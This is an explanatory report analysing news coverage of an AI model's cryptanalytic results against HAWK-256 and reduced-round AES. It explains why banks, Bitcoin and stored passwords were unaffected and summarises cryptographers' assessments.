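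Some of these verdicts are debatable. A stricter reader might call SC Media's headline false, because nobody found a weakness in AES as people use it. A more lenient one might accept The Decoder's, because seven-round AES shares its building blocks with the full cipher that secures the internet. Either way, the articles were much more accurate than the headlines.

None of the fourteen headlines mentions that the attack was on a reduced version of AES. Lack of space only partly explains the omission. A one-line French teaser for Claessens's article mentions HAWK's exit from the contest, a faster attack on a variant of AES and the absence of any immediate threat. The article's headline is longer than the teaser but leaves out two of these points.

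### What the corrections left out

The AES result was harmless because the attack stops at seven rounds and, even there, needs an impossible amount of data. The Hacker News, SC Media and it-daily.net give both reasons. Antipov, Shah and The Decoder give only the first. Their readers learn that the full cipher is safe, but could easily conclude that an attacker can now recover keys from the seven-round version, which would make the result look like the one on HAWK-256. They might then think that only three more rounds protect everyone's data.

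The outlets also chose different words for the version of AES that Mythos attacked. It was "weakened" in the German summary and the *Times*, "simplified" in Russian and Turkish, and "shortened" on ARY News. On 31 July the cryptographer Jon Callas objected to "weakened" on a mailing list where another member had shared the *Times* story. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, preferred "reduced round" and pointed out that cryptographers normally analyze ciphers in this form. The phrase "a weakened version of AES" can suggest that something has happened to AES or that a weak version is in use somewhere. "Seven of its ten rounds" avoids both misunderstandings, and "shortened" is also acceptable.

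Antipov and Shah each added a sentence on why researchers study such versions. Without that explanation, a reader may reasonably wonder why anyone would attack a cipher that protects nothing, and may suspect that the people offering reassurance are hiding something.

Outlets that relied on another outlet's story still reported the limits of the results. SC Media's four-paragraph brief, credited to The Hacker News, mentions the seven rounds, the challenge size, the impractical data requirement and the fact that no software needs to change. Antipov's article links to the *Times* story and gives the same speedup of 200 to 1,000 times, although Anthropic had given 200 to 800. It also includes the *Times*'s reassurance about banks and communications. The claim of an accident appears only in the article's headline, so it probably came from whoever wrote the headline.

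Several outlets made clear that encryption had not been cracked but warned that AI might threaten it later. The German summary says there is no acute danger, then turns immediately to the long term. Tamindir raises the possibility of more complex attacks that do work, and The Decoder writes that AI models could challenge core assumptions behind internet security. Antipov goes furthest, suggesting that AI might come to threaten encryption as seriously as quantum computers would, and sooner. Antipov's article ends with the views of Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency. According to Antipov, Gerstell thinks that today's computing power cannot break strong encryption in a reasonable time. But Gerstell also thinks the models are improving faster than expected, so nobody can rule out that they will cast doubt on the internet's main algorithms within a few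 years.

These are forecasts, and the July results could neither confirm nor refute them. A reporter who clearly distinguishes the forecasts from the results, as Antipov and Tamindir do in their text, has described the events accurately, even if the article worries readers. The false headlines present the feared outcome as something that has already happened.

### The article that mixed up the two results

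TweakTown wrongly reports in the body of its article that Claude attacked a research version of HAWK "with only seven rounds". HAWK has no rounds of that kind. The number applies to AES, and the article correctly gives it there too. The article also wrongly calls HAWK-256 a "post-quantum encryption test scheme" in one place, though it correctly calls it a digital signature system in another.

The summary at the top of the page repeats the mistake, as does TweakBot, an automated question-and-answer feature that draws its answers from TweakTown's own coverage. One of TweakBot's prepared questions is how many rounds the attacked version of HAWK-256 had, and its answer is seven. The error therefore appears three times on the page, which could have seemed to confirm it to a reader checking the odd detail there.

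Unusually for this coverage, the error makes the result look weaker than it was. HAWK-256 is a complete scheme with small keys, and the attack on it works. But the subheading refers to a "weakened" HAWK test, and a reader who had just learned what reduced rounds mean would assume that the model had attacked HAWK with part of its protection removed. The article adds that both attacks "remain infeasible for real-world systems", which is true of AES and of HAWK's two larger sizes but is hard to reconcile with the headline's report of a key recovery in under four hours.

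That time is how long the finished program runs, not the 60 hours that Mythos Preview spent on the method. The headline "Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours" doesn't distinguish the two, and another TweakBot answer attributes the shorter time to Claude. Although TweakTown's article is confused, its main message is sound, since it clearly reports that no production software is at risk. The article on SecurityLab.ru is mostly sound but has a false headline.

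### Two entries in the OECD's incident monitor

The coverage also fed into a public online database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The database gathers news reports about harm and possible harm from AI, and it has two entries on the July results. AI wrote the explanatory text of both, and a notice on each page warns readers not to report the contents as the OECD's official view.

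Both entries class the results as a hazard, meaning they could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, where harm has already occurred. Both note that the AES attack was on a reduced or weakened version. The classification is reasonable, but the reasons given for it are poor.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* discusses Bitcoin, which neither of Anthropic's attacks targeted. It says that no blockchain or wallet has been broken, but that a quantum-resistant scheme is now less secure, and so AI and the quantum computers of the future might plausibly defeat Bitcoin's protections together. This conclusion doesn't follow, because Bitcoin did not use HAWK, and a weakness in HAWK gives a quantum computer no new way to attack the signatures that Bitcoin does use. At most, the failure of HAWK removed one possible replacement for those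 signatures. The entry also lists "Claude and Claude Mythos" as if they were two separate models, and wrongly refers to post-quantum candidates in the plural. These errors, and the mention of wallets, suggest that the text condenses several news items, at least one of them about cryptocurrency.

The title of the second entry, *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns*, would fit among the alarming headlines. The entry's summary describes AES and HAWK as "widely used encryption standards", but HAWK was not widely used, was not a standard and does not encrypt. The summary also mentions cyberattacks in which AI agents were involved, against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider. It presents all of this as evidence of AI's growing ability to compromise critical security infrastructure, although Anthropic's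 results had no connection with those attacks.

Combining the stories also makes the second entry inconsistent. Its summary mentions cyberattacks on two companies, but its explanation justifies the hazard label by stating that no actual harm has been reported. The explanation is more accurate than the summary about AES, making clear that the deployed version was not affected. It also spells the model's name "Mitos" once, so the underlying article was probably not in English.

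The first entry lists only harm to the public interest, while the second also lists economic and reputational harm. Neither refers to the other, and anyone who used the monitor to count AI hazards in 2026 would count Anthropic's announcement twice.

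## Which reports stressed that nothing in use was affected?

Several outlets put the limits of the results near the top of their reports, and one put them in the headline. Their main message, that the results did not threaten today's systems, was correct. They differed in the reasons they gave, whom they asked, and how much they said about the damage to HAWK.

### Limits in the headline and the opening lines

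On 31 July, the security news site eSecurity Planet published *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026), with a line below the headline stating that production encryption systems remain unaffected. The eleven-word headline is the most informative, since it mentions the reduced rounds and the fourteen compared earlier do not.

The Next Web, a technology news site, published *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) on the day of the release. A short summary above the article includes the sentence "No production systems affected.", and the subheading specifies "reduced AES". According to the rest of the headline, years of expert review had missed these flaws. That is fair to say of HAWK but much less so of AES, because experts already knew of attacks on seven rounds.

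Greg Otto, CyberScoop's editor-in-chief, reports in the second paragraph of *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* that neither of the flaws Mythos found affects software now in use. The headline is neutral, and the subheading mentions a post-quantum candidate and a simplified version of AES.

Two French technology sites were about as quick to say so. On Clubic, Claessens wrote in the opening summary that no current system was under threat, while calling the demonstration a turning point for research. On Numerama, the headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *Claude Mythos Preview aurait trouvé deux failles cryptographiques inédites*, uses a verb form that French journalists reserve for unconfirmed claims. It translates roughly as "Claude Mythos Preview has reportedly found two new cryptographic flaws: what Anthropic (really) says". The page's description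 calls both results theoretical, with no impact on production systems.

*Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*, published by Lebanon's L'Orient Today, says early on that the findings pose no threat to systems in use. It also uses the word "theoretical", which is right for the AES attack but too weak for HAWK, because the HAWK-256 attack ran and produced working keys. The article's introduction is less careful, explaining that online payments depend on cryptographic algorithms and then reporting vulnerabilities in "some of these algorithms", although no payment system depended on HAWK or on seven-round AES.

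Two other reports fit this group less well. In one, *Claude descoperă slăbiciuni matematice în doi algoritmi criptografici*, Pană (2026) told readers of Forbes Romania that Claude had discovered mathematical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms. The headline doesn't limit this claim, but the article's web address adds "including a NIST candidate for the post-quantum era", which would have shown readers that at least one of the two was only a proposal.

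On 29 July, the Spanish news agency Europa Press distributed *Anthropic demuestra que Claude Mythos Preview es capaz de hallar fallos matemáticos* (2026), which its Latin American site Notimérica carried. The second paragraph mentions "reduced AES" but describes it as the world's most widely used encryption standard, which is true only of the full cipher. The next two paragraphs explain why cryptography matters and warn that criminals could easily get into online banking without it. The reassurance about systems in use comes in the eleventh of thirteen paragraphs, and the translation changed its meaning. Anthropic had written that the results do not affect production systems, but Europa Press wrote that neither attack was carried out on production systems, which leaves open whether the attacks would have worked there.

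### Rounds, deployment and bank accounts

The reports gave readers several different grounds for believing that they were safe, and some were better than others.

The most exact way to show that nothing in use was affected is to give the number of rounds. Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* explains that AES-128 uses ten rounds, that the attack was on a seven-round version, and that the method does not work on the full cipher. eSecurity Planet says the same and adds that cryptographers study such versions on purpose. Europa Press gives both numbers but doesn't say that full AES is unaffected, so a reader who doesn't know what a round is could think the attack is 70% of the way to breaking it.

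A stronger reason is that nobody could carry out the attack even on seven rounds. The Hacker News says the attack needs about 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which alone puts it far outside real-world use. CyberScoop gave the amount as "over 400 octillion messages" and called it impossible. The true figure is about a hundred times larger, but the difference wouldn't matter to readers. Live Science and eSecurity Planet don't mention the data requirement.

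Reports usually reassured readers about HAWK by noting that nobody had deployed it, whereas AES is safe because the attack on it falls short. Describing both results with "no production systems affected", as Anthropic itself did, was accurate but made them sound equally harmless. If browsers had already adopted HAWK, their makers would have faced an expensive replacement, even though the attack remained impractical against the proposed sizes.

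Live Science speaks most directly to readers with no interest in ciphers. The line below its headline begins "No, AI hasn't cracked the encryption protecting your bank account." The first paragraph extends this to passwords, and the last to shopping, messaging and cloud storage. eSecurity Planet says near the end that nothing so far suggests today's models could defeat the encryption behind online banking, messages or web traffic. These statements answer the question most people have, but they don't explain why, so a reader has to trust the outlet or read on to the part about rounds.

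### Whose word the reports took

eSecurity Planet and Europa Press cite nobody but Anthropic. Everything in Constantin's headline, subheading and summary also comes from the company's post.

The reassurance that nothing in use was affected depended little on Anthropic's word. Anyone can look up that AES-128 has ten rounds and that HAWK was on a list of candidates, and both facts predate the announcement. Anthropic also had more to gain from making its results sound important than from making them sound limited. The flattering claims, such as how little help the model had needed, depended more on the company's word.

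Relying on Anthropic's post alone left at least one report out of date. On 31 July eSecurity Planet reported that, according to Anthropic, HAWK was still under evaluation. That was a fair account of the company's 28 July post, but HAWK's team had withdrawn the scheme on 29 July. If eSecurity Planet had checked NIST's own page, it could have reassured readers more by reporting that HAWK was no longer in the contest.

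Two outlets quoted outside experts. Live Science quoted Thomas Espitau of the post-quantum cryptography company PQShield, who has published research on HAWK and praised the result as major. It also quoted Roberta Faux of the encryption company Arqit, who told readers that they had nothing to change. CyberScoop quoted Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor, which helps organizations manage their digital identities and cryptography.

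All three work for companies that sell security products. This makes Faux's answer more convincing, because a vendor has little to gain from telling people to do nothing. Boehm took the work as proof that NIST's process was functioning, and advised organizations to find out where they use cryptography and prepare for the post-quantum switch. That advice may be sound, but it is close to what Keyfactor sells and doesn't confirm anything about the AES attack. Only Live Science had an outside cryptographer vouch for the reassurance.

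### The Hacker News and the brief built from its article

The Hacker News article is the most thorough of these reports, although its web address contains the word "cracked". The article separates what Anthropic ran from what it only calculated. Most other outlets blurred or omitted this distinction.

The Hacker News reports a complete key recovery for HAWK, but only for the challenge size. It explains that Anthropic ran the whole AES attack only on a much smaller variant of the cipher, and projected the resources needed for real seven-round AES-128 from measurements of the attack's parts. Readers could see from this why "theoretical" suits the AES result but not the HAWK result.

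The Hacker News also checked NIST's list of candidates and its public mailing list. HAWK was still on the candidate list, and nobody had yet replied to the announcement. Anthropic had thanked HAWK's designers for helping to verify the result, but The Hacker News pointed out that this could mean reviewing the proof, running the program, or both. It found no independent reproduction of the HAWK-256 recovery.

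That last observation was worth printing, though it reflects timing more than the attack itself, since the program had been public for about a day. Later on 29 July, HAWK's team confirmed the central claim and withdrew the scheme, which The Hacker News reported in a labelled update at the end of its article. The designers had strong reason to look for a mistake, so their agreement is better evidence than a stranger's reproduction would have been. The Hacker News left the earlier text unchanged, so someone who stops at the third paragraph still reads that HAWK "remains a candidate" and misses the withdrawal.

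SC Media condensed this article into a brief of fewer than 200 words on the same day. Like the original, the brief opens by pairing the "end-to-end" key recovery on HAWK-256 with the speedup on seven-round AES-128. It then repeats the running time, the 96-core server, the removed guessing step and the point that the attack doesn't extend to other candidates.

Some of the wording is firmer in the brief. Anthropic originally said that the model "helped derive" the HAWK attack, while the brief says that the model "has identified" significant weaknesses. The brief also changes the description of the symmetry that the attack exploits from "previously unused" to "previously unknown". The Hacker News begins with "Anthropic says", but SC Media attributes the results to "a recent report by The Hacker News", so a reader could easily think that a news outlet had established the results independently.

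SC Media's brief says three times in four paragraphs that systems in use are unaffected. It leaves out most of what would help readers judge the results: that nobody ran the full AES attack, that no outsider had yet reproduced the HAWK attack, and what had happened to HAWK's larger sizes. It also repeats that HAWK remains a candidate. The brief was published at 11:31 a.m. New York time on 29 July, so that claim was out of date by the end of the day, if not before publication.

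### What the reassuring reports left out

The table compares six of the articles on the points that a careful reader would most want to know.

| Outlet | First clear statement that nothing in use is affected | Impossible data requirement for AES | HAWK's loss of strength | Source besides Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | Third paragraph | Yes | Figures for all three sizes | NIST's website and mailing list |
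| SC Media | Second paragraph | Yes | Not mentioned | The Hacker News |
| CyberScoop | Second paragraph | Yes | Halved, so keys would have to double | Boehm |
| Live Science | Line below headline | No | "Substantially" reduced | Espitau and Faux |
| eSecurity Planet | Line below headline | No | Some sizes may protect less than expected | None |
| Europa Press | None; a looser version in the eleventh paragraph | No | Halved, so keys would have to double | None |

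Most of the six reports say that HAWK became weaker, but few convey how much this mattered for the sizes people might have used. Only The Hacker News gives the drop in estimated work for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, and it rightly adds that both remain impractical to attack. None mentions the lower, unproven estimate of about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512, which is in Anthropic's technical paper but not in its blog post. That figure was the best argument that the HAWK result was serious.

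The articles also said little about what Anthropic expected next, although the company writes in its post of developing "increasingly powerful cryptanalytic results". CyberScoop covered this most fully. In the third paragraph, Otto quoted the statement that these were the strongest attacks found "to date", and returned near the end to Anthropic's open question of what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw with immediate consequences. Otto also reported that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI models able to wreak havoc in cybersecurity were "months away", but that a more recent report had found that the threat level across the internet had not materially changed.

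By contrast, The Hacker News's detailed report omits Anthropic's warning about ciphers already in use. In discussing the future, eSecurity Planet focuses mainly on catching weak designs before anyone adopts them, which is the more reassuring part of Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic had written that models would find flaws "both before and after real-world deployment".

None of the six reports mentions Anthropic's follow-up attacks on other ciphers. The attack on 13 rounds of LEA recovers keys in practice, which the headline-making AES attack can't do, so it supports the forecast better. Anthropic also listed small improvements, less than tenfold, to attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and on SHA-1 and Poseidon, two functions that condense data into a short fingerprint. These gains changed nothing for users, but they showed that the company was already working through a longer list of targets.

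Only The Hacker News gave results from CryptanalysisBench, the 191-task benchmark released eight days earlier. The five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier, and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the next. The Hacker News didn't name the full-strength schemes or say whether anyone uses them, so readers couldn't tell whether the results affected real systems, though "full-strength" sounds worrying beside the repeated assurances about reduced rounds.

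Most coverage also missed a separate attack on HAWK, which a company newsletter, qtonicquantum, pointed out. A researcher disclosed the attack in the mailing-list thread about HAWK. It was found with the model GPT-5.6 and by a different mathematical route. It was weaker than Anthropic's, but the draft was dated 17 July, eleven days before the announcement. The Hacker News could not have known about it, because the thread had no replies when it checked. The omission matters because Europa Press had told its readers that only a few organizations had access to Mythos Preview because of its risks. If another company's model could also find an attack on HAWK, restricting access to Mythos Preview would not be enough to limit such discoveries to a few organizations.

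## Were banks, blockchains or passwords at risk from these results?

These results did not put banks, blockchains or passwords at risk. Nobody was using HAWK to protect money or passwords, and the systems that use AES run all of its rounds. The reassuring reports gave the same answer, but most didn't explain what a bank connection or a bitcoin wallet relies on, so readers had to take it on trust.

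### The fear as outlets reported it

The boldest claim about banks came from Aviatrix, a cloud security company. Its page on the results lists their supposed effects by industry. Under banking, it states that the faster attack on seven-round AES "exposes critical vulnerabilities in banking encryption standards". Under financial services, it calls for an immediate assessment of AES-128. The page cites the article in The Hacker News, which says in its third paragraph that the results affect no production system.

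Other outlets mostly implied the danger. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's quantum plan assumes some algorithms break* (2026) accurately introduces HAWK as a proposed replacement for the signatures that protect online banking and web payments, but a hurried reader could easily miss the word "proposed". Cryptometer's *Anthropic AI Discovers HAWK-256 Weakness, Fueling Debate Over Bitcoin’s Future Security* (2026) connects the test version of HAWK to Bitcoin in its headline.

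The worry about passwords goes back to April, when the news agency AFP published Urbain's *Latest Anthropic AI model finds cracks in software defenses*. The article reported that Mythos was good at exposing weaknesses in software. The line below the headline mentions concerns about hackers "figuring out passwords or cracking encryption", although the story is about software bugs.

### Bank connections

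A bank's website, like any other site, uses a signature and a cipher, usually AES. The browser and the bank use a key exchange, the job SIKE was designed for, to agree on the cipher's secret key. The signatures and most key exchanges rely on elliptic curves or the older RSA system, though some key exchanges now add a post-quantum method.

HAWK can only provide digital signatures, and no one was using it for that. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls it an experimental system, and the university had no reason to play down a scheme its own researchers helped design.

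The AES standard fixes the number of rounds, so a bank can't reduce it to save time. Attackers have sometimes tricked a browser and a server into negotiating a weak cipher, but the two choose from a list of complete ciphers, which doesn't include seven-round AES.

Even a bank that used seven-round AES would be safe from this attack. The current version of TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, recommends changing the key before AES has encrypted about 24 million full-size records, which is about 390 gigabytes, or 2^34.5 blocks. The attack needs 2^105 blocks encrypted under one key, more than a billion trillion times as many, and the attacker would have to choose the contents of every block.

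### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Bitcoin transactions are unencrypted, and anyone can read them. A coin is safe because only its owner can produce the signature needed to spend it. Cryptopolitan's *A Not-Even-Public AI Just Cracked a Government-Grade Cipher* correctly names Bitcoin's two signature methods as ECDSA and Schnorr, which both use an elliptic curve called secp256k1.

In both methods the secret key is a very large number. The public key is the point you reach by adding a fixed starting point on the curve to itself that many times. Computing the point from the number is quick, but nobody had published a practical way to get the number from the point on an ordinary computer. The July attack doesn't help with this, because it works only on HAWK. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography that December, but they didn't say which algorithms had them.

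Ethereum accounts use the same curve as Bitcoin, and the validators who confirm Ethereum's blocks sign with a different elliptic-curve method. Both networks also depend on hash functions, which condense data of any length into a short fingerprint. These fingerprints link each block to the one before, so nobody can change an old transaction without being detected. Neither July paper describes an attack on these hash functions.

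CoinDesk points out that people use AES to encrypt cryptocurrency wallet files. These files contain secret keys, so breaking AES would matter to anyone whose laptop had been stolen. But wallet programs use the full cipher, and Bitcoin's standard software uses AES-256. A thief with a copied file also has only a small amount of encrypted data and can't get the owner to encrypt chosen plaintexts.

### Stored passwords

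Well-run websites hash their users' passwords rather than encrypting them. The site adds a random value to each password, runs the result through a deliberately slow hash function such as Argon2 or bcrypt, and stores the output instead of the password. At the next login, it repeats the calculation on the password entered and compares the outputs. No secret key can turn the stored output back into the password, so a key-recovery attack on a cipher doesn't apply. Someone who steals the database has to guess passwords and hash each guess, and neither July result makes that faster.

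Password managers, by contrast, have to give the password back, so they encrypt what they store, commonly with AES-256. They too use every round of the cipher.

The July finding most relevant to stored passwords was a minor one, an improvement of less than tenfold against SHA-1, which some older websites used to hash passwords. Anthropic gave no details, so it's hard to say what the improvement means. SHA-1 was already a poor choice for passwords long before Mythos, mainly because it runs so fast that a thief can test billions of guesses a second on ordinary graphics cards.

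### What the cryptocurrency press concluded

The cryptocurrency outlets mostly described the present danger correctly. The cryptocurrency news site Brave New Coin introduced Chen's (2026) article, *Mythos Weakened a Post-Quantum Cipher for $100,000*, with the question "Are your Bitcoins safe?" Under the first subheading, Chen answers that neither of the two results "breaks anything you use".

Chen focused more on the cost. People trust AES, Chen argues, because experts have attacked it for 25 years and mostly failed, rather than because anyone has proved it secure. Attacks have always been scarce because few people will spend years speeding one up by a small factor when nobody uses the cipher it targets. If $100,000 of computing can now buy an attack, the old evidence of safety may need reassessing.

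This seems a better question than the one about bitcoins, though the price alone is misleading because it leaves out the researchers' time. The AES result also adds to the record of failure that Chen describes, because the model got no further than seven rounds.

CoinDesk says that the research affects neither bitcoin nor ether, and that HAWK is not among the schemes Bitcoin would move to. But its headline is "Bitcoin's quantum plan assumes some algorithms break. AI just weakened one in 60 hours", and most people would take "one" to mean one of the algorithms in Bitcoin's plan. The article ends by claiming that AI is now stress-testing the schemes meant to carry blockchains through the quantum transition. Anthropic had mentioned audits of other, unnamed schemes, but it reported no attack on any that Bitcoin was considering.

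Cryptopolitan's headline is the most alarming of the group and is wrong about HAWK, which is not a cipher and was not yet fit for government use. Cryptopolitan is much calmer in the article itself, explaining that HAWK-256 is a test size, that Bitcoin never used HAWK and that "no wallet is impacted".

It then discusses quantum computers, citing an estimate that 6.7 million bitcoins, worth nearly $600 billion, have public keys from which a capable quantum computer could work out the secret keys. That risk is real, but the July results don't change how soon anyone will build such a computer or how many coins they could steal with it.

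CoinDesk makes a similar jump when it brings in BIP-361, a proposal that would freeze more than a third of all bitcoin. CoinDesk reports the proposal's argument that time to migrate is running out because attacks are improving by up to 20-fold, and says Anthropic's results "align with that trend". A faster attack on HAWK is very weak evidence about how quickly attacks on elliptic curves are improving, although the results do show that AI can speed up research on attacks.

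### Why blockchains watch contests like NIST's

HAWK's one real connection to blockchains is that NIST's contests are the main source of well-tested options for projects that want to replace their elliptic-curve signatures before quantum computers arrive. Signature size matters more to a blockchain than to a website because every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger has to store every signature. The post-quantum signatures in the table are all much larger than those Bitcoin uses today. NIST finalized ML-DSA and SLH-DSA as signature standards in 2024.

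| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr, as Bitcoin uses it | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 96 bytes |
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 bytes | 555 bytes | 1,579 bytes |
| HAWK-1024 | 2,440 bytes | 1,221 bytes | 3,661 bytes |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,732 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, version with the smallest signatures | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 7,888 bytes |

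HAWK-512 would have taken less than half the space of ML-DSA. Moving up to HAWK-1024 to make up for the attack would save almost no space, so doubling the keys leaves little reason to choose HAWK over ML-DSA.

Bitcoin's developers had not chosen HAWK for BIP-360, a proposal to create quantum-resistant addresses. CoinDesk reports that the proposal specifies three algorithms already standardized by NIST, so that users have a fallback if one fails, while Cryptopolitan names only ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Neither account includes HAWK. ML-DSA also relies on lattices, but the July attack doesn't work against it. SLH-DSA uses only hash functions, so even a general break of lattice cryptography would not affect it.

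Ethereum started preparing earlier. According to the website index.vn, it has had a formal quantum-resistance programme since 2018, and four Ethereum Foundation teams now work on the move full-time. Ethereum's researchers have concentrated on hash-based signatures for its validators. Neither CoinDesk nor Cryptopolitan names any project that had planned to use HAWK. Some smaller project may have experimented with it, but committing to a scheme still under evaluation would have been a considerable risk.

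One of Anthropic's minor findings, a small improvement in attacks on the hash function Poseidon, is more relevant than HAWK to blockchains that people use now, and CoinDesk was right to bring it to developers' attention. Many zero-knowledge proof systems use Poseidon. These systems let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Services called rollups process many transactions away from the main blockchain, then use these proofs to show that the results are correct. If Poseidon failed badly, an attacker might be able to pass off a false result as a true one.

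Nothing like that happened in July. A gain of less than tenfold reduces an attack's work factor by at most 3.3 bits. Anthropic did not say whether it had attacked the full function or a reduced version. Still, rollup developers had more reason to want details of this finding than bitcoin holders had to worry about HAWK.

### The April scare about Mythos and banks

By July many readers already associated the name Mythos with danger to banks. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 40 organizations, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

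Within days, Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of major US banks to a surprise meeting. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic’s secretive Mythos AI can hunt crypto smart contract flaws* reported the meeting alongside a security executive's warning that AI-driven attacks on cryptocurrency could cost billions of dollars. A week before the cryptography results came out, *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve itself had no access to the model for at least three months after the announcement, while other institutions used the time to begin fixing their systems.

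The officials and banks were worried about software. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that advanced models had increased banks' fears of an outage that would make it harder for them to send money. An attacker can cause an outage by crashing key computers, without decrypting any messages.

There was also evidence in April that the model had limits. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found Mythos better at attacks than earlier models, but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own. *The New AI Model That Could Steal Your Life Savings*, published by NYU, quoted an NYU professor who thought the risk to financial systems was real but not unprecedented, and said the sky was not falling.

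Cryptocurrency outlets were telling readers that AI models are good at finding software bugs, whereas quantum computers threaten the mathematics underneath. Chris Smith, who runs the cryptography firm Quantus, said this to CryptoSlate, and the title of Brave New Coin's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Is a Bigger Threat to DeFi Than Quantum Computing* draws the same contrast. (DeFi, or decentralized finance, means trading and lending services that run as programs on a blockchain.) The July results didn't fit this distinction, because an AI model had found weaknesses in the mathematics. This may be why several of these outlets treated a flaw in one scheme as news for bitcoin holders, even though no blockchain was known to use that scheme.

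### How a bug in a library turns into a flaw in AES

Programmers rarely write their own version of AES. They use a library of code shared by many products. The bugs that Mythos had found in cryptographic libraries by April were flaws in how the code implemented the algorithms, though some descriptions made them sound like flaws in the algorithms themselves.

The news site daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's April post mentions "logic bugs in cryptography libraries (TLS, AES-GCM, SSH)". AES-GCM is a common way of using AES that also detects tampering, and the names in brackets indicate which parts of the libraries had bugs. Brave New Coin wrote of weaknesses in libraries "covering protocols including TLS, AES-GCM and SSH". Two sentences later, it warned that flaws "in any of them" could let an attacker forge certificates or intercept private messages. Here "them" refers to the protocols rather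 than the libraries. Someone reading quickly could conclude that AES itself has a flaw, and then take the July news that the same model had found a weakness in AES as confirmation.

Flaws in AES libraries can have little to do with the cipher itself. In February 2026, *Default IV &amp; other issues in aes-js &amp; pyaes modules* (Coopersmith, 2026) passed on a warning about two popular libraries. In one common way of using AES, every message encrypted with the same key needs a different starting value. If a programmer forgot to supply one, these libraries used the same default each time. Anyone who intercepts two messages encrypted with the same key and starting value can combine them to cancel out the scrambling, leaving the difference between the messages. That is often enough to work out much of what they say. The mistake potentially affected thousands of projects, even though all ten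 rounds of AES worked correctly.

The security company Aikido lists a bug in a cryptography library for the programming language Go. A misplaced number conversion let an attacker crash a server by sending it a specially made AES-GCM packet. The bug exposed no keys or messages, and an update fixed it. A journalist could easily have written a headline about a high-risk flaw in AES-GCM, and most readers would have thought the flaw was in the cipher rather than the library.

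Bugs of this kind are the more urgent problem for a bank because they are in software already in use. According to daily.dev, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found by April were still unpatched. A security team that reviewed its use of AES-128 after reading Aviatrix's advice in July would have found nothing to fix in the cipher, and would have done better to check that its libraries were up to date.

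## What did cryptographers make of the results, and what happened to HAWK?

The cryptographers who commented on the July results cared far more about HAWK than about AES, because the attack on HAWK ended a scheme that might have become a US standard, while the attack on AES reached no more rounds than earlier ones had. The most alarming headlines focused on AES, probably because most people have heard of encryption and almost nobody had heard of HAWK.

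### Why HAWK mattered more

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compared the two results in detail on the blog Cryptography Engineering on 29 July. He thought they were "very different in quality" and made five points about HAWK.

The first was that HAWK was only a proposal, and that the attack doesn't carry over to its relative Falcon, which NIST is standardizing. The second was that HAWK had still got fairly far in the contest. The third was that the attack isn't a break "in the sci-fi sense", because doubling the key size would in theory make up for it, though that would sacrifice the efficiency that was HAWK's whole purpose. The fourth was that the attack came with working code. The code runs only against the small challenge size, but Green thought it demonstrated the weakness well enough.

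The fifth point, that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, worried Green most. The attack extended well-known tools, and Green thinks AI is especially good at this kind of thorough work. He also asked Claude for its opinion and quoted its answer that the result was "a little embarrassing for the field". Claude is Anthropic's own model, so it is not an independent source on Anthropic's research, but several human experts said much the same about the techniques the attack used.

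Green found the AES result "much, much less interesting", though it sounds more exciting. The new attack improves on the 2013 one by what Green called a modest constant factor, and it still needs far more computing and data than is practical.

Green also wondered how much of the speedup was real, since it might shrink or vanish if someone worked out every detail of a full implementation. Nobody can run the complete attack, so its running time has only been estimated on paper. Nasr and Carlini timed the main components, and their results make it unlikely that the whole gain comes from how the operations were counted. Green's doubt about the exact factor is still reasonable, though the factor makes no difference to anyone who uses AES.

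Green had a more general reason to expect trouble in schemes like HAWK before ciphers like AES. Cipher designers can pile up messy operations that are quick to apply and hard to untangle. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure that is easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse without a secret. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and Green thinks too few experts have studied them to be certain that no good attacks remain. HAWK fits this description well, since the attack used a symmetry in its lattice. The argument is about likelihood, and Green allowed that AI might eventually make real progress against ciphers too, with entirely new techniques.

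Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, seems to have had similar priorities. The slides for Saarinen's workshop talk, *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), have a section on HAWK but none on the AES attack.

### How much was missing?

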